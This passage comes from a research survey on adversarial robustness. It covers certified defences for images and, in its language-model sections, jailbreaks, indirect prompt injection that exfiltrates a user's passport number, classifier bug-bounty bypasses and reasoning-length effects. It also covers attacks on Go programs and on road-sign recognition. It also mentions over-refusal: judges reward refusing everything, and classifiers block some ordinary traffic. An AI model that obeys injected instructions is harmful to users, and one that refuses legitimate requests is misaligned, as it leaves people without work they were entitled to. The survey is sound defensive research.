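An ℓ2 radius of 1.16 covers very little when an attacker can change every pixel. Changing all $n$ values of an image by $t$ gives a total length of $t\sqrt{n}$. An ImageNet photograph has 150,528 values, and the square root of that is 388, so the radius guarantees the answer only for ℓ∞ changes of up to 1.16/388, or 0.003, which is about three quarters of one brightness level. If the attacker changes only 1,000 of the values, the guarantee still holds for changes of nine levels each.

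Covering the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 with $p$ = 0.99 would require a σ of about 0.75, which is three quarters of the range from black to white. Covering 4/255 on ImageNet would require a σ of 2.6, and that much noise would make almost everything in the photograph unrecognisable.

A better choice of noise can't solve this problem. In *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (2020), Blum, Dick and colleagues proved that any noise that guarantees ℓ∞ robustness for every base classifier must have a variance that grows, on almost every pixel, in proportion to the number of dimensions. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (2020) finds a similar limit for all methods that use only the probability of a correct answer under noise. It suggests that collecting more information about the base classifier is one way to avoid this limit.

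These limits are less severe when the extra pixels are redundant. Cohen and colleagues point out that a high-resolution photograph remains recognisable under stronger noise. If each pixel of a small picture becomes a block of 4×4 identical pixels, averaging each block reduces the noise to a quarter, so σ and the ℓ2 radius can both be four times as large. Since $\sqrt{n}$ also quadruples, the ℓ∞ guarantee stays the same. Higher resolution therefore needn't make the ℓ∞ guarantee worse, but it was already small at low resolution.

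### The best certified accuracies

The table gives leading results from comparisons published in 2026. The ℓ2 budgets of 0.14 and 0.42 are usually written as 36/255 and 108/255.

| Dataset and budget | Type of certificate | Certified accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 2/255 | Bound propagation | 65.08% | 68.39% (same network) |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | Lipschitz | 40.39% | about 74% (best networks) |
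| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.14 | Lipschitz | 81.7% | 85% at a budget of 0.5 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.42 | Lipschitz | 55.8% | 85% at a budget of 0.5 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.75 | Smoothing | 44.3% | – |
| ImageNet, ℓ2 0.14 | Lipschitz | 41.2% | – |
| ImageNet, ℓ2 1 | Lipschitz | 22.4% | – |
| ImageNet, ℓ2 1.5 | Smoothing | 32.7% | – |

The result at ℓ∞ 8/255 comes from SortNet, a network whose design keeps its Lipschitz constant at 1. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) describes Lipschitz methods as the undisputed leaders at this budget. The other Lipschitz results are from Hu and colleagues, and the smoothing results are those claimed in *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026). In another comparison on ImageNet, *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces*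 (2026) found that smoothing with diffusion models had higher certified accuracy than its own method but took 9 to 12 times as long to run.

The WideResNet-70-16 that scored 85% on CIFAR-10 under ℓ2 attacks with a budget of 0.5 should score at least as well with a budget of 0.42. The best certified accuracy at 0.42 is therefore about 29 points lower than the best accuracy under attack. On ImageNet, the usual attack test allows ℓ∞ changes of up to 4/255, and the best score is 62%. An ℓ2 certificate would need a radius of 6.1 to cover all of these changes, but the certified accuracy reported by Cohen and colleagues had fallen to 12% at a radius of 3.

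On MNIST, the gap between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack has almost closed. At an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, the student network trained by Melis and colleagues has a certified accuracy of 93.98%, slightly above its teacher network's accuracy under attack.

Loose proofs explain little of the gap on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The student's certified accuracy is less than one point below its accuracy under attack, which is about five points below its teacher's. The teacher scores about 32 points below the best networks, which are much larger and were trained with millions of synthetic images. But intervals widen with depth, so researchers can't simply train a 94-layer network in the same way.

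Lipschitz networks show how much network size and training data contribute to certified accuracy. When Hu and colleagues enlarged their CIFAR-10 network from 64 million to 256 million weights without adding images, its certified accuracy at a radius of 0.42 fell from 45.9% to 43.3%. With synthetic images added, the larger network reached 54.9%. Adversarially trained networks also overfit and improve with more data, but those results might have depended on the attacks that researchers used for training and testing. Certified accuracy doesn't depend on any attack, so the Lipschitz results are strong evidence that a shortage of training data limits robustness itself.

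### Where a guarantee stops

A certificate covers only the changes in the threat model. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) describes a CIFAR-10 network with 70.6% certified accuracy at an ℓ2 budget of 0.14. Under an ℓ∞ attack at 8/255, which allows changes up to twelve times as large in ℓ2 norm, the network classified only 21.0% of the images correctly. No certificate in the table covers a rotated picture or a sticker on a road sign. A certificate can also guarantee the wrong behaviour, because a few of the allowed changes alter what a person sees in the image while the model provably keeps its original answer.

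A proof that assumes exact arithmetic may also fail on a computer, which rounds numbers. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, found inputs that contradicted the results of a supposedly exact verifier. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) found adversarial examples inside the certified radius of unaltered test images.

*A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) gives an extreme example of a network with only two weights, about 10^−38 and −10^−38. The network's answer depends on whether its single input is positive or negative, so the slightest change near zero can reverse it. Because of rounding, an earlier program calculated a Lipschitz constant of 0, which would mean that no change to the input could alter the answer. Programmers can fix such errors by calculating with intervals that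 are sure to contain the exact values, or by proving that the certifying program is correct.

Supporters of certified defences usually argue that the guarantees, though narrow, end the cycle of defence and attack within their scope. Cohen and colleagues call this cycle a "cat-and-mouse game". Better attacks have shown that many defences without a proof are less accurate under attack than claimed. No future attack at 8/255 can lower the 32.04% accuracy that Gowal and colleagues certified in 2018, unless someone finds a rounding error or a bug in the verifier. Since then, however, the best certified accuracy at that perturbation size has risen by only eight points, much less than the best accuracy under attack has.

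## Language models and the space of possible prompts

A certificate of robustness requires an exact statement of the changes an attacker may make. Researchers have not agreed on such a statement for prompts to language models, the kind of network behind chatbots, so most of the evidence about these models' robustness comes from attacks.

The coverage argument also applies to text. A language model reads tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000^100, or 10^500, possible prompts of 100 tokens, about the length of a short paragraph. Qwen2.5, a family of models from 2024, was trained on 18 trillion tokens. That training text contains at most 18 trillion different passages of 100 tokens, or one in every 5 × 10^486 possible prompts.

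Most of these prompts are gibberish, just as most points in the image cube look like static. But even if only ten tokens made sense at each position, there would be 10^100 prompts, and the training text would contain at most one in 5 × 10^86 of them. Language models still give sensible answers to most prompts that nobody has written before, so, as with images, the count alone doesn't explain the failures.

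### What changes when the input is text

Most attacks on language models are of two types. In a jailbreak, the user tries to get an answer that the developer has forbidden, such as instructions for making a weapon. In an indirect prompt injection, a third party hides instructions in material that the model reads for the user, such as an email. In *Position*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that such problems are harder to define, solve and evaluate than the attacks on image classifiers that researchers had already failed to stop.

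A language model's input is made of discrete tokens, so an attacker can't simply follow the gradient in small steps, as they can when adjusting the pixels of an image. Rando and colleagues describe automated search over text as extremely inefficient and say that human experts still find stronger attacks. A failed automated attack is therefore even weaker evidence of robustness for a language model than for an image classifier.

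*Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) describes an OpenAI experiment in which the attacker could directly adjust the numbers that represent a few tokens inside the model, instead of searching for text that worked. With no limit on the size of those numbers, the attack soon succeeded almost every time. This suggests that language models owe some of their apparent robustness to the difficulty of searching over text. It doesn't prove that a prompt with the same effect exists, because the adjusted numbers don't correspond to any real text.

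Text also has no agreed measure of a small change. Adding "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning, while a complete rewrite can preserve it. For jailbreaks, the distance from an original prompt doesn't matter, because the model shouldn't give the forbidden answer to any prompt. Researchers therefore usually let the attacker write anything.

An image classifier's label can be marked right or wrong, but a prompt has no single correct answer. Someone has to judge whether a paragraph of advice is harmful, and researchers usually leave this to another language model. Rando and colleagues point out that many of these judges count any answer other than a refusal as harmful, and that a defence built around a filter similar to the judge can get a near-perfect score without being effective. A model that refuses everything would also get a perfect safety score.

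Some researchers think jailbreaks should be easier to prevent than adversarial images, because a language model should never explain how to build a bomb, whereas a classifier has to label some pictures "guacamole" and not others. Rando and colleagues reply that a model can convey the same knowledge in many forms, including a series of answers that are each harmless on their own.

### Training on attacks

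Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, describe how Google DeepMind trained its Gemini 2.5 model to ignore instructions hidden in other people's messages:

1. They generated many realistic conversations, with different tools, histories and pieces of private information.
2. They ran automated attacks on these conversations and kept the injected texts that worked.
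3. For each one, they generated a safe response, in which the model does what the user asked and ignores the injected text.
4. They trained the model further on the conversations paired with the safe responses, and also used reinforcement learning, which rewards good responses.

They then attacked the new model with three automated methods, two that write fluent text and one that produces random-looking strings. The table shows how often each attack made the model send the user's passport number to the attacker. The training data included the email tool but not the calendar tool.

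| Attack | Email: Gemini 2.0 | Email: Gemini 2.5 | Calendar: Gemini 2.0 | Calendar: Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluent text, first method | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| Fluent text, second method | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Random-looking text | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

The average success rate fell from 89% to 42%. Protection against random-looking text carried over fully to the new tool, but the most successful attack on that tool still worked almost every time. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training, because Gemini 2.5 is also a more capable model. Shi and colleagues suspect that its greater capability reduced the gains against fluent attacks, and they found that models better at following instructions are sometimes easier to attack.

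The result would have looked much better without attacks adapted to the new model. On 1,799 prompts with injected texts designed for Gemini 2.0, the attack success rate fell from 92% to 18%.

Unlike adversarial training on images, this training did not noticeably reduce ordinary performance. It also worked well with a simpler defence, a warning in the prompt not to reveal private information. In the calendar test with the warning, the most successful attack worked 10.8% of the time against Gemini 2.0 and 6.2% of the time against Gemini 2.5. The warning has a drawback, because users sometimes want an assistant to share their information.

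### Changing the model's internal activations

There are far too many possible prompts to train on them all, but they all pass through the same network. If harmful answers share a recognisable pattern in the network's activations (the values it computes internally), a defence could act on that pattern however the prompt is worded. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024) describes training a model to redirect its activations when they begin to represent harmful content.

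The researchers checked the method by giving the model the opening words of a harmful answer and comparing its activations with those of the original model. The activations had changed direction as intended and had often become much larger. This is evidence that the mechanism works on such examples, but an attacker may find a harmful answer that doesn't produce the usual pattern. Rando and colleagues cite later work in which such methods failed to prevent harmful behaviour reliably, and compare these methods to the detectors of adversarial images that Carlini and Wagner defeated.

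### Classifiers that screen the conversation

A developer can also leave the model unchanged and add a separate classifier that blocks harmful exchanges. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes one such system from Anthropic. The developers generate training examples from a "constitution", a written description of permitted and forbidden content. One classifier reads the prompt, and another reads the answer as the model writes it. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that this system increased computation by 23% and refused 0.38% of ordinary traffic.

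Attackers found ways to elicit answers that looked harmless unless read alongside the question. Cunningham and colleagues therefore built a classifier that reads both together. To reduce the compute required, they then screened exchanges with a lightweight classifier and sent only the suspicious ones to a more compute-intensive one.

In the final version, the first stage is a linear probe, a weighted sum of activations that the guarded model has already computed. For a model with 27 billion weights, a probe takes about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion weights. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, which bases its decision on a weighted average of the probe's score and the separate classifier's score. The two tend to make different mistakes, so together they catch more attacks than either does alone.

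Anthropic offered rewards to people who could get the guarded models to answer eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In the next table, a serious failure is an attack that got answers to more than five of the questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | Attempts | Serious failures | Failures per million attempts | Relative computing cost |
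|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 100% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 | 150% |
| Cheap classifier, then expensive one | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 27.8% |
| Probe, then classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 3.5% |

The final system refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic. It clearly costs less, but the gain in robustness is less certain because there were so few failures. At the first system's failure rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 failures on average, with about a 12% chance of one or none. The true uncertainty is larger because many attempts come from the same people and aren't independent.

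No participant found an attack on the last two systems that got all eight answers at that level of detail. But Cunningham and colleagues report that experts outside the reward programme found such attacks on the third system, using automated tools and substantial effort. The figures in the table are therefore optimistic in the same way that accuracy under attack is for images.

The attacks can also make the answers worse. Two attacks that disguise both the request and the answer lowered Claude Opus 4's score on a test of difficult science questions from 74.2% to 32.3% with one attack and 49% with the other. This loss limits attackers in roughly the way a perturbation budget does, but no rule sets its size, and another attack might lower the score less.

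Other safeguards have done worse. Nasr and colleagues reported in October 2025 that most of twelve published safeguards for language models failed against adaptive attackers.

### More computation before answering

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and a developer can let them write more. Zaremba and colleagues tested whether writing more makes two of OpenAI's models, o1-preview and o1-mini, harder to attack. They didn't train the models on the attacks or tell them about the attacks in advance.

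The benefit of extra computation depended on how clear the rules were. In one task, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore a marked passage that the attacker controlled. In another, it had to answer a question from a web page that contained planted instructions. In most of these tests, the attacker's success rate fell towards zero as the model used more computation. Extra computation made little difference when the attacker could freely reword requests for harmful information, because the attacker could often find a wording that left it unclear whether answering would break the rules.

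Forty human testers also attacked o1-preview at five levels of computation, without knowing which level they faced. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest level and 22.6 at the highest, so a determined person could succeed in an afternoon even at the highest level. The three middle levels all required about 16 attempts, and each average comes from only 20 successful prompts, so the trend is rough.

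*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern in 12 openly available models. Raising the limit on reasoning from 100 to 16,000 tokens increased the share of injected instructions that one model ignored from about 35% to 75%, but resistance to harmful requests hardly changed.

They also found a disadvantage when attackers can read the reasoning. If each token has a small probability $p$ of revealing something forbidden, the probability that it happens at least once in $L$ tokens is

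$$1-(1-p)^L$$

With $p = 0.0001$, this probability is about 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000. In one model, the share of cases whose reasoning stayed free of such content fell from about 90% to below 20%. Wu and colleagues note that the practical harm depends on what the attacker wants, since a forbidden instruction in the reasoning does not necessarily affect the final answer.

*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) connects these results to coverage. It proposes that extra computation helps more when the components of an attacked input are closer to the training data, and it reports larger gains for models that were already more robust. On this account, reasoning helps a model handle new combinations of familiar components but can't make up for missing training.

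### Larger models and more attack compute

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) avoided most of the problems of definition by turning language models into classifiers, such as spam detectors. They tested models with 7.6 million to 14 billion weights against attacks that added a short string to the text.

Without training on attacks, larger models weren't reliably more robust. On film reviews, one attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model but less than 20% of the time against a model with 12 billion weights. On spam, increasing the number of weights from 124 million to 6.7 billion made the attack more successful.

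Adversarial training helped at every model size, often lowering the attack's success rate from above 90% to below 20% in five rounds. Larger models needed fewer attacked examples but more computation to reach a given level of robustness. After training against strings at the end of the text, larger models resisted strings placed slightly earlier, but no model reliably resisted strings at the beginning. This fits the coverage argument, because a person would regard strings at the beginning and the end as nearly the same attack, but the training examples covered only those at the end.

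Howe and colleagues then asked how much more computation an attacker needs when the defender doubles the computation for adversarial training. The attacker always needed less than twice as much to keep succeeding on 2% of spam examples. At a fixed model size, attack therefore gains more than defence from added computation. But larger models took more computation to attack for a given amount of defensive computation, and if this trend continues, defence could eventually need less computation than attack. The defender also trains the model only once, while these attackers had to run a new search for every text.

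A model that takes more computation to attack doesn't necessarily make fewer mistakes. Each attempt against a larger model takes more computation simply because of the model's size. Howe and colleagues found that attacks on Qwen2.5 models of different sizes needed similar numbers of steps. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026), which measures the computation needed for jailbreaks, likewise concludes that increasing a model's size raises this amount without necessarily giving an equivalent gain in robustness.

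### A theorem about guardrails

In *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, Vassilev (2025), of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), argues that a complete defence is logically impossible. In June 2026, after a journal had published the paper, NIST announced that no finite set of guardrails is universally robust against adversarial prompts.

The proof adapts mathematician Gregory Chaitin's version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem. It concerns a checker, a program that accepts a statement only when given a valid proof of that statement. For a forbidden prompt $x$ and a number $n$, the statement is "every program that outputs $x$ is longer than $n$ bits".

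1. There are only finitely many programs of up to $n$ bits, and each outputs at most one prompt. There are infinitely many forbidden prompts, so the statement is true for some of them.
2. Suppose the checker accepted a proof of the statement for one of these prompts. A program could then go through all forbidden prompts and all possible proofs, and output the first prompt for which the checker accepts a proof.
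3. This program has a fixed length apart from the number $n$, which takes up very little space. A value of one million needs only 20 bits. For large $n$, the program is therefore shorter than $n$ bits.
4. So a short program outputs a prompt that supposedly has no short program. This is a contradiction, and the checker can never accept such a proof.

Vassilev's proof doesn't establish the paper's conclusion that some prompts will evade any policy. It shows only that a checker can't verify certain true statements about the length of programs, and the paper doesn't explain how this leads to a successful attack. A guardrail has to decide whether to block a prompt, which doesn't require calculating the length of the shortest program that outputs it. The prompts in the proof are also, by Vassilev's definition, ones that the policy already blocks.

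A guardrail that blocks every prompt is a simple counterexample. It is a finite set of rules, so the theorem applies to it, yet no prompt gets past it. A true impossibility result would need a further assumption, such as that the system must remain useful.

Vassilev's version for real systems, which accept prompts only up to some maximum length, has an additional problem. A program can output any prompt by containing a copy of it, so the shortest program that outputs a prompt is never much longer than the prompt itself. Once $n$ exceeds the length of the longest such program, the statement is false for every prompt, so nobody can prove it. Because there are finitely many prompts, a table listing the right decision for each one would be a perfect guardrail if people could agree on the decisions, but the table would be too large to build, since prompts of 100 tokens alone would need 10^500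 entries.

Even if every guardrail failed on some prompt, that prompt could be easy or practically impossible to find. Suppose just one of those 10^500 prompts defeated a guardrail and an attacker had nothing to guide the search. Trying a billion prompts a second for the age of the universe, the attacker would test only about 4 × 10^26 of them. Real failures are much easier to find. Shi and colleagues estimate that a highly successful attack on an undefended version of Gemini 2.0 cost less than $10 to create. The one serious failure of Anthropic's final system took 30 hours to discover.

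Vassilev's practical advice, which doesn't depend on the theorem, also aims to make attacks too expensive. He recommends constantly searching for new attacks, regularly updating the guardrails and preparing to limit the damage when an attack succeeds. But a defence may protect less than the expense of finding an attack suggests, because one person can find an attack and many others can reuse it until the developer blocks it. Howe and colleagues found that success rates rose smoothly with the computation used for an attack, so a defence that is too expensive to break now may become affordable to break as computation gets cheaper.

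## Go programs, road signs and human observers

Board game positions, like prompts, have no agreed measure of a small change. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, and each tries to surround territory and capture the other's stones. Someone playing against a Go program can change its input only by making legal moves, which may lead to positions unlike any in its training.

### An opponent trained to beat one program

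In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public at the time. KataGo learned by playing against itself. Its neural network proposes moves and estimates the chance of winning, and the program uses the network to search through possible continuations before it moves. The number of "visits" measures how much it searches. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is much stronger than the best human players when it uses 4,096 visits per move.

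The researchers could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to its weights or gradients. They trained a second network, the adversary, as follows:

1. The adversary starts with random weights and plays many games against a frozen copy of KataGo.
2. When the adversary searches, it uses KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.
3. It learns only from its own moves, so that it learns to beat KataGo rather than imitate it.
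4. Once it wins often enough, it faces a later version of KataGo or one that searches more.

The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. It got KataGo to pass its turn when the scoring rules for computer Go gave the adversary the win. This is close to a technicality, and a hand-written rule against early passing stopped the attack completely. The researchers then repeated the training against a KataGo that followed this rule.

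The second adversary gets KataGo to form a large ring of connected stones, then captures the whole ring. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning is typically above 99% for most of the game, and often drops only one move before the capture. This adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo with 4,096 visits. When KataGo used ten million visits, which take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games. With only 50 games, the true rate could be anywhere from about 58% to 84%.

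The same adversary loses to human amateurs, so it doesn't win by playing Go well. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned its strategy from its game records. Without a computer's help, he won over 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. Training the adversary, however, took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo.

### Three defences

KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of the program's training games from positions with such rings. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested this defence and two others. In one, they alternated between training an adversary and training KataGo against it for nine rounds, with 18% of KataGo's games played against the latest adversary. In the other, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods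 of the board, with a vision transformer. They estimate that the resulting program plays at the level of top human professionals with enough search.

| Defence | Adversary | Visits per move by the defended program | Games won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 | Ring attack, trained further | 4,096 | 65% |
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 | New attack without a ring | 512 | 91% |
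| Ring positions in training, May 2024 | Ring attack, trained further | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Last adversary of the nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Newly trained ring attack | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Newly trained ring attack | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring attack, trained further | 65,536 | 78% |

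Training KataGo on ring positions stopped the original adversary from winning at all. But after further training, the adversary won again with slightly different rings. A new attack without a ring induces KataGo to give up two stones for nothing, and a rule against repeating earlier positions then prevents KataGo from recapturing.

The nine rounds gave partial protection. The newly trained adversary needed less than 5% of the defended program's training computation to win most games at 512 visits, but it almost always lost at 4,096. The last adversary of the nine rounds still won 42% of its games at 65,536 visits, after training with 26% of the program's computation. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack took little computation, and that finding the attacks took 18 times as much as training against them. They think a much larger and more varied collection of attacks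 might eventually produce a robust program. Their newest KataGo network dates from May 2024, so the results don't show how later versions would do.

### Coverage without a perturbation budget

Go has about 10^172 possible positions. A trillion training games of 200 moves each would contain at most one in 5 × 10^157 of them. As with images and prompts, the number of possibilities alone doesn't explain the failures, and the choice of training games matters more. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play explores too little, because the program's only opponent has the same strength and chooses moves in the same way.

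A position with a ring is a legal input in its own right, not a slightly altered version of one that KataGo evaluated correctly, so there is no distance for ε to limit. The rest of the coverage argument still applies, since training leaves the network's evaluation unconstrained in some positions and the adversary searches for one where that evaluation is wrong.

Missing examples are only part of the explanation. After training on some rings, KataGo still misjudged rings of other sizes or with other stones inside them, although people find all of these about equally easy. KataGo's developer had suggested that the convolutional network judges a group's safety by a local rule that fails for large groups. The transformer's failure is evidence against convolution as the cause, but a transformer could also learn a poor shortcut. A shortcut that works in nearly every self-play game but can be exploited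 by an opponent would resemble the fragile features that Ilyas and colleagues describe. The Go results are therefore compatible with both accounts.

The Go programs' defeats are harder to reconcile with an unavoidable trade-off between robustness and ordinary performance. Perfect play never turns a won position into a lost one, so a player that is both strong and robust exists in principle. Such a player is hard to find, and Go programs reached superhuman average strength without becoming robust.

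### Stickers on road signs

An attack on a car's camera can use changes that anyone can see. Several research groups have designed stickers that keep a neural network from detecting a stop sign that a driver can still read. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports that printed signs consistently fooled one commercial car's perception system in real driving.

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested a wider range of cars, with four popular models from 2023 and 2024. They drove each car at 5 mph across a car park roof towards stop signs or 25 mph speed limit signs. They used three published methods for hiding signs, and designed the stickers using two publicly available detectors because the cars' own software is secret. They tested 30 combinations of car, sign, method and detector, three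 times each.

Only two of the 30 combinations worked. Both hid a stop sign from the same car every time, but that car still recognised speed limit signs under every attack. The next table compares these results with the inventors' own tests on other academic models. Its last two columns come from further outdoor tests, in which the attacker knew the model.

| Method for hiding signs | Success on other academic models, as its inventors reported | Successful combinations on commercial cars | Known model: average success across distances | Known model: estimated success if the car remembers signs |
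|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 (2018) | 18.9% | 1 of 10 | 56.8% | 6.6% |
| SIB (2019) | 46.1% | 1 of 10 | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| FTE (2022) | 89.8% | 0 of 10 | 47.5% | 5.2% |

The last column reflects one difference between a classifier and a driving system. A classifier gives an answer for each camera frame, but a car must decide whether there is a sign by the time it reaches the spot. Wang and colleagues showed each car a sign for as little as one second, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still registered the sign.

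Such a memory makes signs harder to hide and easier to fake. Suppose a car makes five independent attempts to detect a stop sign, and stickers block each attempt with 80% probability. They block all five only 33% of the time. A fake sign with only a 20% probability of fooling the detector on each attempt will fool it at least once 67% of the time. In the outdoor tests, a fake sign made with the SIB method had an estimated success rate of 64.2% against unfamiliar academic models, compared with 12.4% for hiding a sign. The low success rates for hiding signs from commercial cars therefore don't apply to fake signs, which the researchers didn't test on those cars.

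However, memory can't explain which of the four cars the attacks fooled. The only car they fooled had memory, and the only car without memory resisted all six attacks on its stop-sign recognition. Differences between the cars' networks and the academic detectors probably matter too.

The sample is also small. Three failures in three runs are compatible with a true success rate of up to 63%. Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least a third of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023, but that figure counts all sales of five brands, one of which they didn't test. They also had to rebuild all three methods, because the inventors hadn't released their code. An attacker who obtained a car's software could design stickers for it directly.

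### What real attackers do

Criminals already try to get past classifiers that filter spam, malware and fake login pages. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) conclude that these attackers use simple tactics instead of the algorithms in research papers. Their evidence includes 100 phishing pages that evaded detection and a 2021 anti-phishing contest. According to *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023), Apruzzese's team couldn't identify any attacker who had computed gradients. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) relies on the same finding for network intrusion, so it isn't independent confirmation.

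An attacker doesn't need gradients to exploit a brittle model. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) points out that an attacker could try random changes to a file and keep the ones that work best. That would be a less efficient search for the same weaknesses.

*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2025) reviewed eight supposedly real cases, mostly from a public database. Several were academic demonstrations. In others, security researchers found a weakness and reported it to the company. In one of these, researchers got malicious files past the antivirus product Cylance by inserting text it associated with harmless programs. Only one case was an evasion attack by criminals with a known loss. Fraudsters in China used stolen photographs and faked video to pass a tax office's face recognition,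 and obtained $77 million. They impersonated real people convincingly, rather than adding a change that a person would ignore.

These records probably undercount attacks. A successful evasion may go unnoticed, and a company that notices one has little reason to publicise it. Raff and colleagues also excluded attacks that people devised entirely by hand, although Apruzzese and colleagues found real attackers using such tactics. The same rule would exclude many jailbreaks of language models. The case reports are fair evidence that attacks with research algorithms were rare or well hidden, but we can't use them to estimate how often such attacks happened.

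### Managing the risk without a robust model

Even if attacks are rare, a robust model might be worth having if it cost nothing. Raff and colleagues weigh its benefit against its lower accuracy on ordinary inputs. Let $A$ be the ordinary model's accuracy, $p$ the share of inputs that are attacks, $c_n$ the cost of an ordinary error and $c_a$ the cost of a successful attack. They assume that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds and that the robust model makes errors equally often on attacked and ordinary inputs. Leaving aside the cost of training, the largest loss of accuracy $z$ at which the robust model still breaks even is

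$$z = \frac{p\,c_a\,A}{(1-p)\,c_n + p\,c_a}$$

If $A$ is 95%, attackers target 1% of inputs, and a successful attack does as much harm as an ordinary error, the acceptable accuracy loss $z$ is 0.95 percentage points, so the robust model must be at least 94.05% accurate. If a successful attack does ten times as much harm, $z$ rises to 8.7 points.

No existing robust model meets the assumption about attacked inputs. The best CIFAR-10 network of Bartoldson and colleagues loses about 1.7 points of clean accuracy and still fails on 26% of attacked inputs. If errors on clean and attacked inputs were equally harmful, it would break even once attacks made up about 2.2% of inputs. Raff and colleagues say robust training can also easily take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary training. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate a far smaller ninefold increase per training step, though the most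 robust networks also train on many more images.

A company can instead try to reduce the number of attacks. It can require a credit card or a registered key for access, add hand-written rules that don't depend on the model, and retrain regularly so that old attacks stop working. Checking a random sample of predictions by hand would also give it an estimate of $p$. Sometimes an attacker has an easier option than fooling the model. For example, someone able to alter a hospital's scans could probably change the patient's record directly.

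The argument is weakest where attackers have plenty of time to study the model or could gain a lot by fooling it. Raff and colleagues recommend robust models for governments, banks and companies that supply models to others, and accept that Cylance had few alternatives because anyone could buy its product and take it apart. They also expect attacks on models to become more attractive as companies fix their other weaknesses. Their argument is about how much brittleness costs a typical company, and the models remain just as brittle.

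### People as targets

Adversarial examples are defined using human judgement as the standard, so people look robust from the start. To test people as they would another classifier, researchers have to check whether small changes alter people's answers too.

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, treated the human visual system as a model with unknown weights. They adapted computer vision models to match the first stages of human vision, then made adversarial examples that transferred strongly between those models. These examples influenced the answers of people who had limited time to look. The result suggests that people and networks share some sensitivities, at least at a glance, but it doesn't show that people would make the same mistakes with unlimited time.

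Gaziv and colleagues (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, used robust networks to design small changes to images. These changes could strongly alter which category people saw, and could steer them towards a chosen one. Changes designed with ordinary networks had no such effect. Gaziv and colleagues regard their estimates of human susceptibility as lower bounds, because even a robust network is an imperfect model of human vision. They leave open whether such a change exists for every image.

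If people keep their new answer after a long look, the alteration has arguably changed the picture's meaning, and a network that gives the same answer isn't wrong. People are clearly mistaken only if they would return to their original answer after a longer look. Any comparison between people and networks therefore depends on viewing time as well as the size of the change. A network receives exact pixel values, while a person sees the picture on a screen, at some distance and for a limited time.

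People resist most changes that fool ordinary networks, and they correctly labelled almost two thirds of the attacked images that had fooled the best CIFAR-10 network of Bartoldson and colleagues. Human vision is therefore good evidence that a system can withstand those changes and still recognise objects well. It is weaker evidence that a system can withstand every small change, because nobody can compute gradients through a person's brain. All attacks on people so far have been transfer attacks, which can fail even against a very fragile target, as Nakkiran's non-transferring examples did.

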